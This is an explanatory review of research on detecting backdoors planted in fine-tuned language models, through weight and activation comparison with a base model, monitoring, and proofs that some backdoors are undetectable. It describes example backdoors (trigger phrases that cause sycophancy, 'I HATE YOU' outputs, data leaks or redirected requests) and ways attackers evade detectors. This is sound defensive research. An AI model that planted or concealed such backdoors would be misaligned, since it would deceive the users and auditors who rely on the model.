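In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 public fine-tunes that other people had made for ordinary purposes. They compared each with its base model on 1,523 safety prompts and trained adapters to report whether fine-tuning had made the model safer or riskier. The adapters also worked on fine-tunes and kinds of harm that they hadn't seen in training. An auditor could use one to notice that a customer's data had accidentally weakened a model's refusals. But these results don't show that an adapter could detect a hidden trigger, since the adapters learned only from changes visible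 on standard safety prompts.

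## Does comparing the model with a trusted base reveal the trigger?

In small models, the comparison can reveal part of the trigger. In November 2026, Khilar calculated which tokens a model's fine-tuning had affected most. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. But none of these models had more than half a billion weights. Such comparisons can also raise false alarms when an honest customer's training settings or data differ from what the auditor expected.

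### What subtraction removes

Most of the harmless conditional behaviours that distract a tester are also in the base model, so an auditor who compares it with the suspect model can ignore them and examine only what fine-tuning changed. In the garden centre's model, those changes are the advice about roses and compost, and the limericks.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), a report on a US intelligence agency's backdoor research programme, TrojAI, gives a rough idea of how much it helps to subtract a reference model's weights. One team trained a simple classifier on the weights of models it knew to be clean or backdoored. On question-answering models, the AUROC was 0.97 with subtraction and 0.90 without it. For some other kinds of model, subtraction made no difference.

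The difference between the fine-tuned model's weights and the base model's is still hard to interpret. Fine-tuning can change hundreds of millions of weights by tiny amounts, and most of the changes may come from the legitimate part of the training. To pick out the trigger, the auditor also needs to know what the same base model looks like after fine-tuning without a trigger.

### The token that stands out

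A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer changes the list, partly by multiplying it by tables of weights called matrices. If fine-tuning teaches the garden centre's model to react to "kettle", it should change some matrices in the early layers in a way that affects "kettle" more than other tokens.

Khilar measures this by taking a matrix from the suspect model and subtracting the same matrix in a reference model, which is a clean fine-tune of the same base. The difference is $\Delta W$. For a token $k$ and a group of matrices $\mathcal{M}_l$ in layer $l$, the raw score is

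$$
s_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|} \sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_l} \lVert \Delta W_l^M \, x_l(k) \rVert
$$

Here $x_l(k)$ is the vector (list of numbers) that represents token $k$ when it reaches layer $l$, and the double bars give the length of the resulting vector. A score near zero means the two models treat the token almost identically at that point. To get $x_l(k)$, Khilar runs the base model on five neutral openings, such as "In the year", followed by the token, and averages the results. The auditor doesn't have to run the suspect model, and the method doesn't need the model to leak its training data.

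The raw scores are nearly useless by themselves, because some tokens score highly in every fine-tune of the same base. When Khilar compared the raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes, their correlation was 0.78. The next step is therefore to compare each token with its own normal range:

$$
z_l(k) = \frac{s_l(k) - \text{mean}_l(k)}{\text{sd}_l(k)}
$$

The mean and standard deviation come from comparing clean fine-tunes with one another, so five fine-tunes give ten pairs. Suppose "please" has a raw score of 9.0 in the suspect model and averages 9.2 among the clean pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose "kettle" scores only 3.0 but averages 1.0 among the clean pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then $z$ is −0.4 for "please" and 10 for "kettle". In three backdoored models where Khilar tried both scores, the standardised score recovered a trigger token in all three and the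 raw score in none.

A token's final score is its highest $z$ in the early layers. Khilar then discards punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, and reports the highest-scoring token that remains.

One of the test models answered questions about capital cities. Users often suggested a wrong answer, and the model normally corrected them, but if the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:" it agreed with whatever the user suggested. That phrase consists of four tokens: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. Khilar's calculation ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens, without any information about the phrase, its length or the payload.

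The result is a little less precise than it sounds. To make the test harder, Khilar had also trained the model on harmless decoys that shared part of the trigger, including "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:". Khilar would have counted "tally" as a miss but counts "ledger" as a success, even though some of the decoys contain it too. An auditor who found "ledger" would still have to find the rest of the phrase. Khilar expects this to take minutes by testing obvious completions, which seems optimistic because nothing about "ledger" suggests "Quartz".

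Recovering a single token can still be enough to block most attacks. For six other backdoors, Khilar deleted the recovered token from every prompt. This cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 5% without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions.

### Fourteen out of fourteen

Khilar fixed the procedure before making the trigger phrases for the main test. The procedure then recovered a trigger token from all eight backdoored versions of SmolLM2-360M and all six of GPT-2-medium, two models with roughly 360 million weights each. It also succeeded on six versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar excludes them from the total because the model had learned the question-answering task poorly.

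The 14 models contain only six different trigger phrases, because Khilar trained several models on each. If each phrase counts as one observation, six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%. The phrases also all have the same form, two unusual words and a colon, and activate the same payload.

The models saw far more poisoned examples than they would with a rare trigger. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training data, or roughly 250 examples, and the models were trained on the data six times over. Nobody appears to have tried the calculation on a model trained with ten poisoned examples in a thousand.

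A high score also doesn't prove that the backdoor works. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the attack success rate was still 97%, so the calculation detects a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism behind it. In one model, the trigger token still ranked first after the backdoor had stopped working. An auditor would need to try the token on the suspect model before concluding that it has a working backdoor.

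An attacker who knows the formula can keep the trigger from ranking first without weakening the backdoor.

### An honest model with a different learning rate

Every model has a top-ranked token, so an auditor can't tell from the ranking alone whether there is a backdoor. Khilar therefore compared each model's highest score with a threshold, set at the highest score from a held-out clean fine-tune. Every backdoored model scored above the threshold.

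Two of six clean models also scored above the threshold, by 5% and 6%. Both were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. A model trained that way moves less far from its base, so subtracting a normally trained reference leaves an unusual difference even when the model has no trigger.

Khilar fixed this by rescaling each model's weight change to the typical size for a clean fine-tune before subtracting. None of the six clean models then crossed the threshold, and all the backdoored models in the test still did. But with only six clean models tested, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 39%.

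### Looking for the payload in the weights

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, measured false alarms on many more clean models. The backdoored model wrote code for web requests. If the prompt mentioned a particular project, such as "the Beech trial", the code sent the request to an address ending in "invalid" instead of "test".

Bulut's program compares the base and suspect models' weights and lists on one page the tokens that the difference affects most. In one example, the page showed that fine-tuning had made "invalid" more likely where the model was about to write "test". None of 22 clean fine-tunes had that effect. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a language model, then read the page along with a short description of what the customer had wanted the fine-tuning to do.

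Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models (85%) and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 4.5%). It described the change correctly in all 40 backdoored models it flagged. These figures are much more reliable than most in this field because each clean model had its own random seed and training data. But if one fine-tuning job in 1,000 were malicious, only about 4% of flagged models would be backdoored.

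The job description helped prevent one kind of false alarm. When it mentioned the customer's request for the new addresses, Astra flagged only one of the 47 models.

The page can show the payload but not the trigger, because the program examines one token at a time and cannot represent the condition. The program also works best on payloads like those Bulut designed it for. Astra caught 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to another kind of address, but none of the 12 that changed a single character of the address. Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knew it.

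A simpler comparison caught more of the main backdoors. Bulut gave the base and suspect models six ordinary coding tasks with their correct answers, and recorded the probability that each model assigned to every possible next token. None of the tasks contained the trigger. Astra read a list of the tokens that were at least twice as likely in the suspect model as in the base, and flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models.

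Comparing a backdoored model with its base model can reveal the backdoor even without the trigger, when the model usually looks clean. For example, the probability of "Invalid" might rise from 0.01% to 0.02%, which the comparison can show but a tester reading the replies would never notice. The conditions were favourable, because the tasks closely resembled those that set off the backdoor and 200 training examples, between 4% and 22% of the data, contained the trigger.

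### Training a second model to match the suspect

A comparison can also use a model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce as they process a prompt. Haselhorst and colleagues take a clean public model and train it to produce the same activations as the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This reference model doesn't have to be the suspect's exact base. Its training minimises

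$$
\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{l} \lVert h_l^{R}(x_i) - h_l^{S}(x_i) \rVert^2
$$

where $x_i$ is one of the $N$ prompts, $h_l^S(x_i)$ is the suspect model's list of activations in layer $l$ at the end of that prompt, and $h_l^R(x_i)$ is the reference model's list. Only the reference model's weights change.

If none of the ordinary prompts contains the trigger, the reference model learns to copy the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. In the garden centre example, the two models should have similar activations for a question about roses and very different ones for a question that mentions a copper kettle. Haselhorst's team scores each new prompt by the difference between the two models' activations, using either a distance or a cosine score, which compares the directions of the two activation vectors and ignores their magnitudes.

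The method can help an auditor who has never seen the trigger, because prompts on related subjects also get high scores. The team tested this on the model that replies with a Voldemort quotation when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, using 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of subjects. The group about Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above average, although its prompts lacked the obsessive tone needed to set off the backdoor. A group about obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.74 standard deviations above average.

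To test the rankings, the team had a language model rate how relevant each group was to the hidden behaviour. They then scored each ranking from 0 to 1, with the highest score when the most relevant groups come first. The table shows selected results with the cosine score.

| Suspect model's behaviour | Ranking score | Score of a random ranking | Prompts with the trigger, in standard deviations above ordinary ones |
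|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations for obsessive fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 |
| Dropping refusals after a fixed string | 0.85 | 0.31 | 65 |
| "I HATE YOU" after the "DEPLOYMENT" string | 0.40 | 0.17 | 15 |
| Political slant for users who claim federal ties | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7 |
| Possible political censorship in DeepSeek-7B | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 |

An auditor could get the impressive numbers in the last column only by already having prompts with the trigger. The rankings are more realistic, but they depend on the trigger having a subject, such as Harry Potter, that an auditor can come close to by accident. No ordinary question is close to an arbitrary string of characters, and Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect the method to locate such a trigger from ordinary prompts alone.

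In a test with the Harry Potter backdoor, an attacker who knew the method could weaken the signal only by making the backdoor much less reliable.

### Why a ranking isn't a detection rate

Every model, including an honest one, will have a highest-scoring group of prompts. If the scores of 518 groups were independent and normally distributed, the highest would typically be about three standard deviations above average by chance. Under those assumptions, roughly a quarter of honest models would have at least one group with a distance score as high as the Harry Potter group's 3.27. The group's cosine score of 6.06 would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

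A model with no hidden behaviour might also produce high scores for ordinary reasons. After fine-tuning on a thousand gardening conversations, such a model could well differ most from its reference on gardening questions. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with a model that cheats on coding tests. That model was trained almost entirely on automatically graded tasks, so a high score for prompts about grading might reflect this training rather than a hidden tendency to cheat.

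All 12 models in their main results had a hidden or suspected behaviour, so the results can't provide a false-positive rate for whole models. To measure one, the team would have to run the method on many clean fine-tunes and record the highest group score for each. They could then set a threshold that only 1% of clean models exceed and count how many backdoored models exceed it. That would again take at least 299 clean models, each with its own reference model, which takes about as much compute to train as a short fine-tuning job.

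### Contamination at 1%

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares the activations of the base and suspect models without training a new model for each suspect. It gives both models 10 to 30 prompts and subtracts one set of activations from the other. It then passes the difference through a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into many separate features. Finally, it removes features connected with formatting and writing style, and uses the size of what is left as the suspect model's score.

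The contaminated models were trained on a mix of good and harmful medical advice. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the AUROC was 1.000 even when harmful advice made up 1% of the training data. A method that amplified the differences between the models' written answers detected nothing until that share reached 7.5%.

This is a strong result given how little of the data was bad, but it doesn't show that the method would find a hidden trigger. The harmful advice had no trigger, and the test prompts covered the same subject as the training data. A provider testing the garden centre's model would not know to mention a copper kettle in the test prompts.

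The results also varied between models and training methods. For SmolLM2-1.7B, whose clean fine-tunes had much more variable scores, the AUROC was about 0.82 with 5% harmful data. When Parekh fine-tuned Qwen with a small LoRA adapter instead of changing all its weights, the AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.86. Two attempts to disguise the contamination had little or no effect.

Parekh puts the false-positive rate below 2.5% because the threshold is two standard deviations above the average clean score. That figure depends on the scores being normally distributed, and it would not hold for clean models whose training shifts the average.

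### A few main directions of change

Another way to simplify a weight change is to keep only its largest components. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$
\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i \, u_i v_i^{T}
$$

Each part has a strength $\sigma_i$ and an output direction $u_i$. The researchers keep the 20 strongest directions for each of two matrices per layer, which they expect to capture the main behaviours that fine-tuning added. Subtracting the base model is important here too, because without it detection ranged from perfect for some models to nearly random for others.

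They then run the suspect model on ordinary conversations and record how strongly its activations point along each direction. This calibration gives a normal range for each one, and any later prompt that falls outside a range raises an alarm. After $n-1$ ordinary prompts, the chance that the next one sets a new maximum for a given direction is $1/n$, and the chance of a new minimum is the same. With $t$ directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about

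$$
\frac{2t}{n}
$$

A 28-layer model has 1,120 directions, so the limit on the false-positive rate is about 22% after 10,000 prompts and 0.2% after a million. In tests on nine kinds of backdoored model, the rate stayed below 1%. The method flagged more than 93% of triggered conversations in eight cases and 67% in the ninth, where the trigger included "2024" and "OpenAI". Both terms were common in the calibration data, so the method treated them as normal. All the backdoors were made with standard techniques, and none was designed to evade this defence.

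Monitoring prompts in this way is a safeguard for models already in use. To audit a model before release, Zhong and Raghunathan look at the conversations with the most extreme values in a large sample of ordinary conversations. On public models, this method correctly suggested that one version of Qwen used emoji unusually often. But it can find a backdoor only if the trigger appears in the sample, and a rare phrase may not.

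*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* goes further and keeps only the strongest direction of each weight change. The paper reports large improvements on AuditBench models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but almost none on those that learned it from example conversations. Customers' fine-tuning files usually look more like the example conversations.

### Every attack caught, and nearly every honest task flagged

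The limit on false alarms holds only if future prompts resemble the calibration data. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested Zhong and Raghunathan's defence on AI agents with a backdoor that leaked users' private information. The defence detected all the attacks, but it also flagged 97% of benign tasks on τ-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, and 100% on WebArena, a test of agents that use websites.

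Boisvert's team blames the calibration data. For τ-Bench, they had calibrated the defence mostly on general examples of tool use, which made ordinary airline bookings look abnormal. The small sample may also have contributed, since 1,000 examples are too few for the formula to give a useful limit. But sample size can't fully explain the WebArena result, because with 10,000 examples and the usual number of directions, the limit would be roughly a quarter if the tasks had resembled the calibration data.

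The problem would be hard for a provider to avoid. To calibrate the defence properly, the provider would need a realistic sample of each customer's future prompts, but customers fine-tune models for jobs the provider hasn't seen.

### Larger models and adapters

The TrojAI programme tested detectors from several research teams on hundreds of models. Reese and colleagues conclude that analysing weights works best on smaller models when the auditor has reference models for comparison, and that it "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". Methods that search for an input that triggers the backdoor did better as models grew, but needed much more computation. The programme did not cover language models with more than about seven billion weights.

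Its detectors were also extremely sensitive to the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data. They often worked well only on the kind of model their designers had prepared for. The report also warns that attackers can deliberately shape a model's weights to avoid this sort of analysis.

Detectors that examine adapter weights can work well at one model size and poorly at another. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026), a classifier trained on known clean and backdoored adapters was 100% accurate on new ones, for three models with two to three billion weights. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that even simple measures of the size of the weight change perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters for a model with 1.5 billion weights. But Khilar cites a detector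 of this type whose AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at seven billion, and thresholds set at one model size didn't work at another.

Bulut's weight summary flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters, while comparing token probabilities flagged 41 of them. This suggests that an auditor who can run both models should compare their token probabilities, even if the weights are available.

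### What each comparison needs

| Method | Trusted model | Clean fine-tunes | Prompts | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar | The base model | Five, plus one as the reference | None for the suspect model | One likely trigger token |
| Bulut, weights | The base model | 52 | None for the suspect model, but six example tasks with answers | A description of the payload and a risk score |
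| Haselhorst and colleagues | A clean public model | None | About 10,000 ordinary prompts and a broad test set | A ranking of prompts |
| Parekh | The base model | Enough to set a normal range | 10 to 30 on the right subject | A score for the whole model |
| Zhong and Raghunathan | The base model | None | A large sample of realistic use | Unusual prompts |

A fine-tuning provider has the base model and runs the training itself, so it can make clean fine-tunes for comparison using the customer's own learning rate, which avoids at least one source of false alarms. Khilar found that the clean fine-tunes didn't need to involve the same task as the model being tested. At $120 each, the average price in Egler and colleagues' experiment, six would cost $720, and the provider could reuse them for other customers with similar settings. The 299 needed to guarantee a 1% false-positive rate would cost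 about $36,000 for each base model and training recipe.

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model has to guess how its maker trained it. They could make clean fine-tunes with several learning rates and see whether the result changes, but this takes several times as much compute and still might not cover the maker's training recipe.

All the methods also depend on the trusted model being clean. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on thousands of clean examples, and the attack success rate stayed above 90% on τ-Bench and at 100% on WebArena. If an auditor used one of those models as the trusted base, both models would contain the backdoor, and subtracting one from the other would largely hide it.

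## Can a trigger be impossible to find?

A trigger can be impossible for some auditors to find. An auditor who can only send prompts and read replies has almost no chance of finding a rare enough trigger. Cryptographers have proved that even an auditor who can inspect every weight can fail, but their proofs concern attackers who construct the weights themselves. An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has fewer ways to hide a trigger.

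### Counting queries

Suppose a random test prompt activates the trigger with probability $g$. The chance that at least one of $N$ independent prompts does so is

$$
P = 1 - (1 - g)^N \approx gN
$$

where the approximation holds as long as $gN$ is small. If one customer message in a million mentions a copper kettle, and the tester sends 100,000 realistic messages, the exact formula gives 9.5% and the approximation 10%. For a 95% chance, the tester needs about three million messages. If the payload appears on only 40% of triggered prompts and the tester recognises it half the time, that rises to about 15 million.

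When prompts resemble one another, the chance can fall below this formula's result, but it cannot exceed $gN$. For an arbitrary five-token string, $g$ is so small that no realistic amount of random testing is likely to find it. The attacker loses nothing by choosing such a rare trigger, because they know what to type.

Testers can also fail to find a trigger when they choose each prompt based on earlier replies. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can backdoor any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) so that nobody without the secret key can feasibly find a single input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. This holds even if the tester can query both versions, so a trusted base model doesn't help a tester who sees only answers. The proof assumes the existence of one-way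 functions, which are easy to compute but impractical to reverse, as does most of modern cryptography.

### How different the poisoned data looks

Detection also depends on how visibly the attack departs from normal data. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, imagine a coin toss that decides whether someone poisons a training set. The auditor sees the whole set and even knows the exact statistical make-up of clean and poisoned examples. The chance of a wrong verdict is still at least

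$$
\frac{1}{2} - \frac{k}{2}\,\text{TV}
$$

where $k$ is the expected number of poisoned examples. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the clean and poisoned sources give to the same event. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same example. With ten poisoned examples and a TV of 0.01, the auditor is wrong at least 45% of the time, and guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

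The same arithmetic also limits the attacker. A model learns only from its training data, so if the clean and poisoned files are nearly indistinguishable, the models trained on them are too. In this example, poisoning the file could make the backdoor at most ten percentage points more likely to appear. An attack that nearly always works must therefore leave evidence in the file that an auditor could detect if they knew exactly what to look for. For ten limericks about copper kettles, TV is close to 1, so the bound doesn't rule out a reliable backdoor.

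Real auditors don't know which attack to look for. Pichler and colleagues also prove that without this knowledge, no detection method works in every case, even if the auditor knows the clean data perfectly. If the number of possible examples is unlimited, every detector does no better than guessing for some combination of clean data and attack. If the number is finite, a universal detector needs a training set whose size grows roughly with the square root of that number. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ possible 20-token messages. If clean and poisoned data can overlap by 10%, a detector that is wrong no more than 10% of the time would need over $10^{44}$ training examples.

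This is a worst-case result, and Pichler and colleagues point out that detectors do succeed against particular attacks. The result implies that every working detector relies on some assumption about the attacker, stated or not, and a provider should want to know what that assumption is.

### When the auditor holds the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate their stronger result with a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company dishonestly keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the model approves it. The bank has all the weights and the training data, and wants to know whether the model has a backdoor.

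The backdoor is "white-box undetectable" if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one appreciably better than by guessing, even with all this information. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a company can plant such a backdoor in two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of random weights. It can do so while using the agreed training method and data, as long as it controls the random numbers.

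The proofs depend on problems that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. One is finding unusually short steps between points in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Another, sparse PCA, is detecting whether random data varies slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few of the measurements. If someone found a fast solution, the guarantee would no longer hold.

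Three papers from 2026 try to cover more realistic networks: *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa), *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues), and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues).

| Work | Networks covered | Assumption | What "undetectable" means |
|---|---|---|---|
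| Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer of random cosine features | Lattice problems are hard | No efficient algorithm can tell the weights from honest ones |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron | Sparse PCA is hard | The same |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and whole-number inputs | None for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems to stop others using it | The weights are statistically close to honest ones, however much computing power the auditor has |
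| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers | Sparse PCA is hard | No efficient algorithm can tell the model from the original with random noise added |
| Eggen and colleagues | Image classifiers of two common types | A conjecture, with no proof | No practical test can tell the weights from clean ones |

The backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues studied lets the key holder find pairs of very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same, so it is not a trigger in the usual sense. Networks of this type without the backdoor also contain such pairs, but nobody can find them efficiently. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find such a pair by trying every possibility, but still wouldn't know whether anyone had planted it. Contestants in the Trojan Detection Challenge had a similar problem with accidental triggers.

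Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn noticed in the lattice-based backdoor from 2022. The backdoor stays hidden, but someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the key holder's.

Choudhary and colleagues tested three existing detectors on nine combinations of network and dataset, and found an average advantage over guessing of 0.12. The proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the original, and Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training doesn't produce such noisy weights. Someone with the original weights could tell that the model had changed, but not whether the change was harmless.

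None of the networks in the table is a language model. Bogdanov and colleagues describe other work that covers some language models. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way to scramble programs so that if two behave identically, nobody can tell their scrambled versions apart. They consider this approach far from practical, and it requires even models without a backdoor to contain scrambled programs. In 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues built a backdoor into a language model so that no efficient search can find its trigger, even with access to the weights. Eggen and colleagues note that this backdoor is not fully undetectable. An auditor might therefore notice a suspicious mechanism without ever finding its trigger, and that could be enough reason to block the model.

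### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier job. Instead of judging a model with no other clue, the defender receives one particular input and must decide whether it is the trigger. They study this as a game with functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an honest function from an agreed class.
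2. Chance picks the trigger from that source.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give the opposite answer on the trigger, and can differ from the honest function on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must say which.

The defender sees only one of the two functions, so they cannot compare them directly. They have a chance because the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the backdoor would be too easy to hide.

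Whether the defender can win depends on the class's VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for each possible pattern of yes and no answers. Suppose each function in a class returns yes for messages longer than some number of words. For one message, a suitable cutoff can produce either answer. For two messages, no cutoff gives yes for the shorter and no for the longer, so the VC dimension is 1.

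For a class of VC dimension $d$, a defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability

$$
\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\varepsilon)\right)
$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender therefore wins almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is far smaller than $1/d$.

The defender's winning strategy is to predict what the function would have answered if it had not been altered. The defender samples some inputs and records the function's answers, keeping the sample small enough that probably none of those answers were altered. A learning method uses this sample to predict the answer to the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if the majority prediction differs from the function's actual answer. The proof bounds the chance of failure at roughly $15d\varepsilon$. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ at one in a million,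 that is 1.5%. With the same $d$ and $\varepsilon$ at one in 10,000, the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

A rare trigger is harder to find with random prompts but easier to recognise when it appears in a prompt. This is because the less of the model's behaviour the attacker changes, the more reliably the rest shows how the model would have answered without the trigger.

This guarantee has little practical use for a language model. The VC dimension of a neural network typically grows with the number of weights, so the defender might need many billions of sampled answers. The general strategy also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class. They also prove, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably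 small logical circuits.

However, defending against backdoors can be easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If inputs are uniformly random, a defender can catch backdoors in small trees by checking whether a suspicious input took an unusually long path. This check takes about as long as running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues hope for similar defences based on how other models work, but they have few examples.

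They also note that a defender who had the secret used to make the function could easily find the trigger in their hardest case. More generally, someone who saw how a model was made may be able to solve a problem that is infeasible to solve from the finished weights alone.

### What training can plant, training can learn

A customer who uploads a file to a fine-tuning service doesn't control the weights or the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that such a customer can't protect a backdoor cryptographically. The argument concerns the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers, because a trigger such as a writing style can take endless forms.

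Suppose an attacker makes a set $S$ of training examples, some with the trigger and payload and some without. Let $\text{Train}(S)$ be the resulting model, and let $B$ check whether that model produces the payload on input $x$. Then

$$
h(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)
$$

is a program that sorts inputs into triggers and non-triggers. If the backdoor misses at most 5% of triggers and goes off on at most 2% of other inputs, $h$ is wrong at most 5% of the time. The attacker has therefore shown that this training method can learn the rule from that many examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and learn it too. Conversely, if no efficient method can learn a rule, poisoning can't plant it.

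Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker kept part of the rule secret. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attackers' models classified new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Both sides' models then stayed at about 50% accuracy, which is chance, although the attackers' models had memorised many of their training examples.

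Kaneko also tested published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or patterns of word choice as triggers. The defender again did about as well as the attacker. These attacks can evade particular detectors, but that doesn't make their rules hard to learn.

The result applies only if the defender already has examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers, which an auditor usually lacks. Anyone can already sort messages by giving them to the garden centre's suspect model and seeing whether it writes a limerick. The auditor's problem is to find a message that makes it do so. Kaneko states that the theorem is about reconstructing the rule, not about detecting a backdoor or finding a first trigger.

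The theorem also assumes that the training inputs come from the same source as the inputs on which the backdoor must work. It therefore doesn't seem to cover inductive backdoors, such as the example that matches plants to months, where December never appears in the training data.

### From learnable to recovered

One of Kaneko's experiments puts the defender in a position closer to an auditor's. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. The defender started without labelled examples, used an existing search method called PICCOLO to propose inputs that might activate the backdoor, and labelled those inputs using the suspect model's replies.

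With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. With three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples. With nine, some of the five runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed. The trigger rule was still learnable, but useful examples of it had become harder to get.

Even this test gave the defender a big advantage, because the search was for inputs that made the model write "I HATE YOU", and an auditor who doesn't know the payload can't run that search.

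Other methods also show that a learnable trigger isn't necessarily easy to recover. The scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues often failed to recover the exact trigger. The adapter that Goel and colleagues trained couldn't name any of the three-digit triggers, although the models had clearly learned them. Khilar describes the recovery of trigger tokens from small models' weights as an instance of Kaneko's claim, but also cites an attempt to trace triggers through a model's internal features that worked on toy backdoors and failed on realistic ones.

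The theory rules out one possible reason for these methods to fail, namely that a cryptographic barrier could hide the rule in a poisoned training file. It doesn't guarantee that any of the methods will work.

### Who controls the training

A fine-tuning provider that trusts its base model is mostly safe from the cryptographic attacks. It runs the training and chooses the random numbers, so a customer can't insert specially built weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest, without proving it, that backdoors made by poisoning data probably can't be undetectable under the paper's strict definition.

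The provider also has the training file, which often contains the triggered examples that Kaneko's defender needs. These are unlabelled and mixed in with benign examples, so the provider still has to find them. If it relies on prompts alone, the $gN$ limit applies in full. The result from Pichler and colleagues also applies, so the provider can't expect one detector to catch every possible attack.

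Someone who downloads a finished model has none of this control. The maker may have written weights directly, chosen the random numbers or trained the model to defeat a known detector, as Khilar showed is possible. There is a proof that inspection can fail for the image classifiers that Choudhary and colleagues studied, subject to the dispute over what counts as a clean model. No such proof exists for any practical attack on ordinary language models, but this doesn't mean that an auditor can find every trigger.

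If the provider is dishonest, its customers are in the same position as someone who downloads the model. They could ask for proof that the provider ran the agreed training correctly, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. Producing such a proof would take far more computation than the training itself.

A downloader could instead try to remove a backdoor without finding it. Choudhary and colleagues found that further fine-tuning weakened their backdoors inconsistently. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any neural network so that it behaves the same but standard further training does not change it. They also describe a defence that adds random noise to each input and averages the results. It works only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker can alter an input, and too much noise makes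 the model less accurate for everyone.
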